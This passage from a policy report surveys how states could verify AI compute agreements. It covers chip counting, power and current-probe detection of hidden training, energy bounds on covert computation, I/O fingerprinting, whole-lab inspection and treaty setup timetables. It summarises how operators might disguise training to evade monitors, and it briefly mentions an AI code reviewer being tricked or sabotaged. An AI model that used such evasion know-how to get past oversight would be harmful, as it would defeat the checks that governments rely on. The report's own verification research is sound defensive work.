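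The formula also assumes that inspectors choose the racks at random and the operator can't predict or influence the choice. If the operator could declare some racks off limits for repairs, it would include the false ones. Inspectors should therefore treat any rack they aren't allowed to open as false until they have other evidence.

It also assumes that inspectors recognize a false rack when they open one. If good replicas fooled them half the time, a false share of 5% would be as hard to find as one of 2.5%, and inspectors would need to open 119 racks instead of 59.

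A cheat would be harder to catch if it took all the chips from a few racks. Taking one chip from every rack would remove 3,125 chips, but a team that counted carefully would notice in the first rack it opened. Emptying 98 racks would remove about the same number, and a team that opened 59 racks would have roughly a 15% chance of finding none of the empty ones.

Repeat visits help if the team draws a new sample each time. A team that checked 59 racks on each of four visits would have about a 91% chance of catching a 1% shortfall that lasted all year.

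### Seven claims, from easiest to hardest

Inspectors who visit a declared site can check some claims about it much better than others. The ratings below are for inspectors who don't rely on the operator's word for anything.

| Claim | Confidence today | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site exists | Very high | A visit | None |
| It has the declared capacity | High | Rack count, sampled serial numbers, power at full load | Small shortfalls and good replicas |
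| Its chips are switched off | High for a whole hall | Sealed circuit breakers and a meter on every power supply | A few chips running in a busy hall |
| No chips have left | Fairly high | Cameras at the exits and repeated serial-number checks | Gaps in camera coverage |
| Only inference is running | Moderate at best | Measurements of power or electric current | Few tests, none of them in a working data center |
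| No training run exceeds a limit | Low | Power readings and company records | Hidden work can fit within normal power use |
| A particular model is running | Very low | Company records | The best independent methods are still in development |

None of the 2026 experiments directly tested the claim about switched-off chips, so its high rating rests on the fact that a chip can't compute without electricity. If inspectors open and seal the breakers for a hall and a trusted meter stays near zero, the chips inside are not working. The meter must also cover the backup generators and batteries. Confirming that one rack is off while the rest of the hall is running is much harder, because a single rack uses only about 0.03% of the power in a 3,125-rack cluster. Each switched-off rack would need its own seal or meter.

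Cameras and serial numbers can show that chips have not been moved. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that inspectors could request a particular chip by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby embassy. Operators can remove chips without much trouble, and staff at one American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips a year because of faults. Export officials have not tried requesting chips this way, and a treaty inspectorate would probably ask for the chip at the site gate instead of at an embassy.

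The other check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is probably nearby. Researchers have built a rough version for H100s, and NVIDIA is developing one for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. A skilled operator might still fool the system, and it can't locate chips that are turned off or disconnected from a network, such as those in a warehouse or on a truck.

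### Telling training from inference

Training produces a recognizable pattern in chips' power use. The chips calculate at high power, exchange results at lower power, update the model's internal numbers and start again. In a large training run, this cycle takes about a second. Inference has no update step, and its power use varies less regularly as users' requests come in.

Modern chips already take readings that can help reveal AI training, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings a second from nine models of NVIDIA chip. They made 1,404 recordings of training, inference and other work, then taught a program to recognize training. It was right 98.2% of the time, without access to the AI model or its data. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases,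 where they had disguised the training in ways the program had not seen before.

A data center's operator controls the software that reports these readings and could send inspectors false ones. The method would suit a cloud company checking on its customers. Rival states would first need chips that prevent their owners from tampering with the readings, and such chips do not yet exist.

Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They recorded five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before.

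Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested a program on each disguise after preparing it with examples of the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, though an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. But inspectors would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence to guard the probes.

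Both experiments searched for signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a monitor that flags anything that doesn't match recordings of the work an operator has declared. With this approach, inspectors don't need to predict how an operator might disguise training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

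The monitor needs a recording of all the declared work and nothing else. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the monitor may sound an alarm almost constantly, which at least reveals the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training with no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several days and occasionally run a known training job to check that the monitor detects it.

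These results are encouraging, but the experiment used a model with only 168 million internal numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and it did not include the kind of disguise that had worked best in the two earlier studies. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless scientific calculation. A cloud company with thousands of customers would struggle to declare every kind of work in advance.

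False alarms could overwhelm inspectors at a large site. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should trigger many monitors at once. They could also put probes on only a random sample of chips, but an operator who could tell which chips were monitored could run forbidden work on the others. Putting identical dummy probes on the other chips might hide which ones were monitored.

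A meter on the whole building's power supply would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the one-second rhythm of training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second.

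The simulated operator could hide from this program only by making its work extremely irregular. The best version of this method hid training in 73% of five-minute samples, but the program still detected 87% of such runs within a day. Irregular training also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result in small experiments on a real chip.

No one has yet tried the program on a real data center's power supply. Other machinery or software with a similar rhythm could also trigger it, and electrical equipment between the chips and the meter could weaken the signal. Inspectors could reasonably use the program as an early warning and follow up with questions and a visit. They would need better evidence before accusing a government of cheating.

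Distinguishing training from inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that their patterns could grow more alike as AI systems develop. Companies can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers, so a site that runs only inference isn't necessarily harmless.

### Why a power meter can't enforce a training limit

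To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know how much computation took place. Power use is an unreliable guide because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run its declared work efficiently, report a normal energy total and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work could be hidden this way. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, and call this fraction β. Leaving aside the energy used by fans and other overhead, which gives the operator some extra room, the energy limit is:

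**β = h × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ hidden cost**

Here, h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest costs are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly need, and the hidden cost is the least that a hidden operation could need. If declared work uses half the machine's capacity, its operations need between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and hidden operations need 0.5 units, then β is 0.5 and the operator could hide work that would use half the machine's capacity.

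Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. This sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. β can still be greater than 1, because the hidden work may use a faster number format. On an NVIDIA A100, for example, 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so hidden 8-bit work can perform as many operations in half the machine's time as 16-bit work could in all of it.

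In measurements on A100s, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so even an inspector with a perfectly accurate meter couldn't rule out more hidden work than the machine's full capacity in the declared format. That figure combines the worst value of each uncertain quantity, and a real operator might not be able to achieve them all at once. But the researchers found an actual schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity.

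Inspectors could do much better if they were able to repeat the declared work under known conditions and measure its energy use. With the strictest set of extra conditions, β fell to 0.059. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the same β applied, its operator could still hide about 1.8 × 10²⁶ of them, which is 180 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

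### Confirming which model is running

Inspectors can use an electrical signal as evidence that a chip is training a model, but they need evidence about the data going in and out to identify which model it is.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device would compute short codes, called cryptographic commitments, from everything passing through and send only the codes to inspectors, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick some codes at random and request the matching data, which would go to a secure facility. Computers there would repeat the work with the declared model and check that the answers matched.

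Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. A simple optical splitter would let the operator see everything the inspectors received, so the operator could confirm that no secrets were leaking. The inspectors' workload would be manageable because the sampling formula for racks also works for records. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handled.

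The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want the design to work for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. It is meant to stop an operator from sending out the results of hidden work. The operator could still do the work, and guards would have to make sure nobody carried the results out or added another cable.

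Repeating a calculation can give a slightly different answer, and an operator could try to hide information in the difference. The design also relies on the operator storing enormous amounts of data for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

Two companies are building equipment to test such ideas. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot system that uses network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team decides how to attack them and will publish the results, including failures.

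This is probably the most useful kind of test, because a system's builders are not the best judges of whether it can be fooled. So far, the companies have described their projects but reported no results. The experimental evidence is also narrow, since Amodo supplied the H200s for both current-probe experiments.

### Putting inspectors inside the AI companies

AI Frontiers argues that states don't need to wait for any of this technology. Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would have full read-only access to the other country's leading AI companies. They could visit offices and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips had been doing.

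Much of the information inspectors need already exists. AI companies log their experiments to track computing costs and preserve research results, and an AI Frontiers article claims that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start by asking what the jobs that used the most computing power were for, then use AI systems to search the rest. The article suggests that a forbidden training run would be very hard to hide from them.

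Inspectors with this much access could check compliance with rules that can't be verified with a power meter, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves. They would also give the other side a much better idea of whether a large training run was a routine update or a new and more capable model.

The main weakness is that the company produces the records. The proposal doesn't explain how inspectors would know that a log was genuine or complete. A company acting alone would find it hard to fake everything, because its logs, code, electricity use and staff messages would all have to be consistent. But a government could order the company to keep a second set of systems hidden from inspectors, and could provide experts to make the first set convincing.

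Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check whether companies are obeying a ban on certain research. He rates records supplied on request as weaker evidence than full-time auditors, but easier for companies to accept. He also sees problems with using AI to review code, because inspectors would have to make sure that the review covered all the code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the AI. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might use the company's own AI agents, which would make both harder to ensure.

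Independent measurements would make records more trustworthy. If a log showed a cluster idle overnight but the inspectors' meter showed it at full power, the company would have to explain the discrepancy. Comparing power use in this way wouldn't expose a forbidden training run that the company had recorded as permitted work. But inspectors could also pick jobs at random, rerun short parts of them, and check whether the results and power use matched the log.

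A large training run involves many engineers, any of whom could be a witness, and witnesses are harder to fake than files. Scher points to a US financial regulator's program that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But an engineer who reported a secret government project would take a far greater risk than an employee who reported accounting fraud, especially in China.

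Undeclared sites are a more serious problem, because inspectors inside a known company can't see a project elsewhere. Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge. AI Frontiers proposes looking for them with sales records and satellite images, but these could still miss a large number of chips.

Secret sites would be a bigger problem for a rule that limits AI research than for one that limits frontier training. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a secret site would be hard to hide, but research can take very few. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two well-known AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

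AI Frontiers is right that whole-lab inspection could begin without new inventions. Such inspection would probably be good at catching a company that broke the rules without its government's help. But calling it robust goes too far for an agreement between the United States and China, where each side mainly fears that the other government will cheat.

### Agreements that could rest on present means

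Existing equipment could support an agreement in which states declare large clusters and let inspectors count the chips. With cameras and repeat visits, it could also support a cap on each declared site's capacity. An agreement to shut down particular clusters would be even easier to check, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the power was off and the chips were still there. In all three cases, states would need other evidence about undeclared sites.

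Inspectors can also count chips to confirm that a site has too few to break a training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold as the computing power above which a violation becomes possible. The MIRI draft sets its threshold at sixteen H100s, which would need about two years at full speed to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶, or about two months with a faster number format. States could therefore enforce a limit by breaking up or switching off every cluster above the threshold, but they would lose the legitimate uses of those clusters.

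If large clusters kept running, a training limit would have to rely on whole-lab inspection, backed up by power meters. That might satisfy governments that mainly feared a reckless company, but not one that expected its rival to run a well-funded deception. A rule allowing only approved models would be harder still to verify, since it would depend almost entirely on records the operator controls.

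Rules that limit a site to inference are the most likely to become practical next. Two governments could test the meters and current probes during trial visits to commercial data centers. They should agree beforehand to treat an alarm during a trial as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of a violation, because a faulty sensor could otherwise cause a diplomatic crisis.

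## Published estimates and a worked timetable

Two governments that had prepared could probably inspect each other's largest AI clusters within about nine months of starting to build their inspectorates. Without preparation, the same job could take about four years, mostly because countries would need laws letting foreign inspectors into private buildings. Published estimates range from "almost immediately" to decades, mainly because they measure different things.

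### What the published estimates measure

The longest technical estimate is for AI chips with built-in controls, such as a meter that counts operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the firms began now, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

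| Source | Estimate | What would exist at the end | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | "Almost immediately" | Inspectors counting chips and setting up cameras | Existing equipment and a willing host |
| Scher and colleagues | Days or weeks | A list of large data centers | Owners' reports, sales records and visits |
| Baker and colleagues | No date | Six separate ways to check what chips are doing | Research, pilot projects and attempts to fool the equipment |
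| Harack and colleagues | Within a few years | Checks on AI development and use in data centers | Serious effort and new verification hardware |
| Aarne and colleagues | 5.5 to 8 years | Chips with built-in controls in wide use | New designs and the replacement of old chips |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | "Years or decades" | Four institutions, including an international agency and a chip treaty | The history of nuclear governance |

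These estimates are mostly compatible, because inspectors could start counting chips next year while engineers spent the rest of the decade developing better ones. Harack and colleagues similarly rate agreements twice, once for today and once for after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal, but could verify rules on data center computations only after the five years.

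The gap between "a few years" and eight years comes from differences in how soon each monitoring method could be ready. Baker and colleagues point out that engineers could add some monitoring devices to existing chips, such as taps on network cables and power sensors. Controls inside the chip have to wait for a new generation of chips to replace the old one. The paper's staff-based methods, such as interviews and whistleblower programs, could start sooner than either.

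*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", meaning that working systems or prototypes exist. This rating describes the technology and gives little indication of how long inspections would take to set up. It also depends on the type of inspection. The paper cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destroying sample hardware to examine it. Its designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

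The short estimates leave out the most work. MIRI is probably right that inspectors could count chips with present equipment, but its estimate doesn't include hiring inspectors or changing the law so that they can enter data centers. The plan by Scher and colleagues to register most chips quickly relies on a statistical curve in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. They fitted the curve to data on known AI supercomputers, so it could be wrong if many chips are in places nobody has surveyed.

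### A formula for the setup time

A rough schedule needs only five numbers:

**total = legal authority + the longest of (declarations, staffing, access rules) + baseline inspections**

Legal authority is the time until the treaty is binding and national law allows inspectors in. Each term in brackets is the time one job still needs after that date, so work finished earlier doesn't add to the total. Governments can do the three jobs in parallel, so only the longest term counts. The last term is the length of the first round of visits.

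The formula leaves out the time needed to negotiate the treaty, which could take longer than everything else. It also assumes that inspections start only after all three jobs are finished, although South Africa's inspectors started before most of their site agreements were ready.

### A prepared bilateral start

The INF Treaty shows what two rivals can do when the detailed rules are already in the text. Starting from Reagan's order to create an inspection agency on 15 January 1988, the steps were:

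| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | 15 January to 1 June | 4.5 months |
| Longest remaining job | 1 June to 1 July | 1 month |
| Baseline inspections | 1 July to 29 August | 2 months |
| **Total** | | **7.5 months** |

Building the agency took most of those months but largely overlapped with ratification. The one-month wait after the treaty took effect was part of the treaty's schedule.

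The total runs from signature, so it excludes the negotiations. New START took nine months to negotiate after the two presidents had agreed on its main limits. If an AI treaty took as long to negotiate, the first round of inspections would end about a year and a half after the political decision.

AI clusters would change some of the numbers. The next table keeps the INF schedule and replaces one step at a time.

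| What changes | New value | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7.5 months |
| 200 inspectors visit 100 sites at a pace they can sustain | 3 months of inspections | 8.5 months |
| Governments need the MIRI draft's full 120 days for declarations | 4 months | 10.5 months |
| Hiring starts only once the law is in place and takes as long as it did for the chemical treaty | 7 months | 13.5 months |
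| Negotiators still have to write the access rules and take as long as the authors of the IAEA's model agreement | 9 months | 15.5 months |
| A lower threshold brings in 1,000 sites, but there are still only 200 inspectors | 30 months of inspections | 35.5 months |
| Domestic law takes as long as it did in the United States after the chemical treaty | 32 more months | 39.5 months |

The seven months for staffing are the sum of the ten weeks between the chemical treaty's last required ratification and the start of training, and the 20-week course. The 30 months for inspections are based on ten-day visits by teams of six. Smaller clusters would take less time to count, so 30 months is probably too high.

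Domestic law, rather than anything about AI hardware, has the largest effect on the timetable. The INF Treaty mostly avoided this delay because governments owned nearly all the sites. The declaration threshold has the second-largest effect. If negotiators set a low threshold without hiring many more inspectors, the first round of visits could take longer than everything before it.

Nine months for the access rules may be optimistic, because the IAEA's committee began with a complete draft and eight years of inspection experience. Two governments would have fewer parties to satisfy, but they would trust each other less than many of that committee's members did.

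### A multilateral start

The chemical treaty is the better guide if dozens of countries join and a new international body does the inspecting. The first inspections of American commercial plants came just over seven years after the treaty was signed in January 1993. The next table shows that timeline with the main delays removed one after another.

| Version of the schedule | From signature to first inspections of American commercial sites |
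|---|---|
| As it happened | Just over 7 years |
| American law is ready when the treaty takes effect | 4 years 10 months |
| Countries also ratify without the 27-month wait | 2 years 7 months |
| Inspectors also have no weapons sites to visit first | 2 years 2 months |

The last row most resembles an AI regime. Adding three months to visit 100 sites brings the total to nearly two and a half years. That is much longer than the bilateral schedule, mainly because the chemical treaty could not take effect until two years after it opened for signature. Its preparatory commission used that time to write detailed rules, whereas the INF negotiators had written most of theirs before signing.

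A multilateral AI treaty could set a shorter minimum wait if its text included the detailed rules, but the treaty would then take longer to negotiate. A small group of countries could also start and let others join later. The treaty would then take effect after two or three ratifications instead of 65, and the slowest legislature would delay inspections only in its own country.

### Which preparations save the most time

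Preparation saves time only if it shortens the step that is delaying the rest. Suppose two governments have a treaty but have prepared nothing else. All the slower values above apply, except that the governments inspect only the 100 largest sites. Each row of the table adds one more job finished in advance.

| Jobs finished in advance | Total | Longest remaining job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 months | Domestic law |
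| Domestic law | 16.5 months | Access rules |
| Access rules as well | 14.5 months | Staffing |
| Staffing as well | 11.5 months | Declarations |
| Declarations as well | 8.5 months | The treaty's own one-month wait |

If the governments trained every inspector first but left the law until last, they would still need 48.5 months. Doing the other jobs during the 32 months of lawmaking would cut the total to about 40 months. A government with enough political support for only one preparation should therefore start with the law.

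Legislators could pass a law in advance that requires owners to report large clusters, creates a procedure for warrants and protects company secrets. The law would take effect only when the treaty does, except that the reporting duty could start immediately, since a government has its own reasons to know where its largest clusters are. But some legislators would be reluctant to approve foreign inspections under a treaty they had not seen, so they might have to pass the reporting duty first and the access rules later.

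Trial visits would speed up the access rules by replacing guesses, such as the ten-day visit in these schedules, with measurements. If trials showed that an honest operator and a competent team needed twenty days, the first round would take six months instead of three, and both governments would know to hire more people. Baker and colleagues also recommend pilot projects with companies or government AI institutes, and contests in which outsiders try to defeat the monitoring equipment. These would mostly help a later agreement that limits training.

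A roster costs much less than a standing inspectorate. Each government could choose a few hundred engineers, interpreters and former inspectors, complete their security checks, and get their employers to agree to release them. They could practice together for a week or two a year. Each government would need to update its roster as people changed jobs.

Drafting declaration forms is the easiest preparation to begin. Officials from both countries could fill in the same form for an imaginary data center and compare the results. If one side reported twice as many H100-equivalents as the other, they would have found the problem with number formats before it led to an accusation.

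Scher and colleagues list other steps that governments could take now: tracking chips within their borders, paying for trial verification projects that use satellite images, and sharing the locations of large data centers with other leading AI countries. They also advise against building covert data centers, because these would make a later declaration harder to believe. All of these steps are useful even if no treaty follows, except perhaps sharing locations, which mainly helps if the other side does it too.

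### What the United States and China have started

The United States and China have not announced any plan to declare or inspect data centers. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they did agree to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House promised another exchange by November but did not say what would count as an incident.

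US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep humans in control and set up the alert channel. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about risks.

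The result was modest. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Published accounts of the summit don't describe a separate session of the dialogue.

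The incident channel could still help with inspections, because it needs some of the same groundwork. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A declaration of large clusters also needs a reporting duty and an agreed threshold. American lawmakers could put both reporting duties in one bill, and the staff who ran the channel could later exchange the declarations.

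Scher and colleagues describe what they call a hypothetical path from talks to a treaty, with no dates attached. Their second stage includes communication channels between senior officials and annual confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, which would cover data center locations and capacities. The United States and China have agreed on a channel but not on the disclosures, which would be the first real step toward declaring clusters.

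American policy currently favors a bilateral arrangement over a new international body. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations. Mutual inspections by national teams could fit both statements, though neither Kratsios nor Trump has proposed them.

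Competition over chips makes any declaration harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, Reuters reported. China might reasonably fear that a list of its clusters would show Washington which restrictions were working and where to apply the next ones. Negotiators could try to ban the use of declarations for export controls, but the ban would be hard to enforce because American officials would still know what the declarations contained.

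Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations can currently support, VOA reported. If he is right, the schedules above have no starting date yet. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Whether AI changes too quickly for inspections

A serious objection to the project is that the regime would be out of date before it was ready. Companies build larger data centers every few months, new chips replace old ones, and better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the same work. This objection is much stronger against a slow schedule than against a fast one.

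The table assumes that the power capacity of the largest data center keeps doubling every ten months and that the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year.

| Schedule | Length | Growth of the largest site | Cluster that can do what 100,000 H100-equivalents do at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared bilateral | 8.5 months | 1.8 times | 46,000 |
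| Multilateral without the main delays | 29 months | 7.5 times | 7,000 |
| Unprepared bilateral | 48.5 months | 29 times | 1,200 |

After about 25 months, the cluster in the last column would shrink below 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. A regime that took longer to set up could still inspect the largest clusters, but its first list of sites would omit many clusters able to do what only the largest could do when the work started.

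Distributed training could make the problem worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger. If the method worked at their scale without much loss of speed, a state could train one without any site large enough to require declaration.

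Harack and colleagues design for these conditions from the beginning, assuming that distributed training will work well and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They still think that states could verify rules on data center computations. Under these assumptions, inspectors have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, so the system would take longer to set up, though it would also last longer.

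Inspectors can count new chips without having predicted them. A register can list any new model once the parties agree on its value in H100-equivalents, and the same visit procedures work for a new building. Current probes and power meters, however, may need new tests for each generation of chips. The pace of change is therefore much more a reason to start simple inspections soon than a reason to delay them.

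The treaty also needs a quick way to change its numbers. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can revise definitions and inspection methods, but the Executive Council can veto the changes. Changes to the main text need the Council's consensus, and a general review takes place every three years. The largest data center would grow about twelvefold between reviews at the current rate, and the draft's commentary suggests that the interval may need to be shorter.

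Easy revision makes it harder for governments and companies to know what they are agreeing to. A company might accept inspections of five large sites and then find that a lower threshold had added fifty small ones. The negotiators could limit this risk by agreeing on a schedule in advance, such as halving the threshold each year unless both governments decide otherwise. Because algorithms improve threefold each year, halving would only slow the loss of coverage. A faster schedule would maintain coverage, but the inspectorate would have to grow to inspect the added sites.
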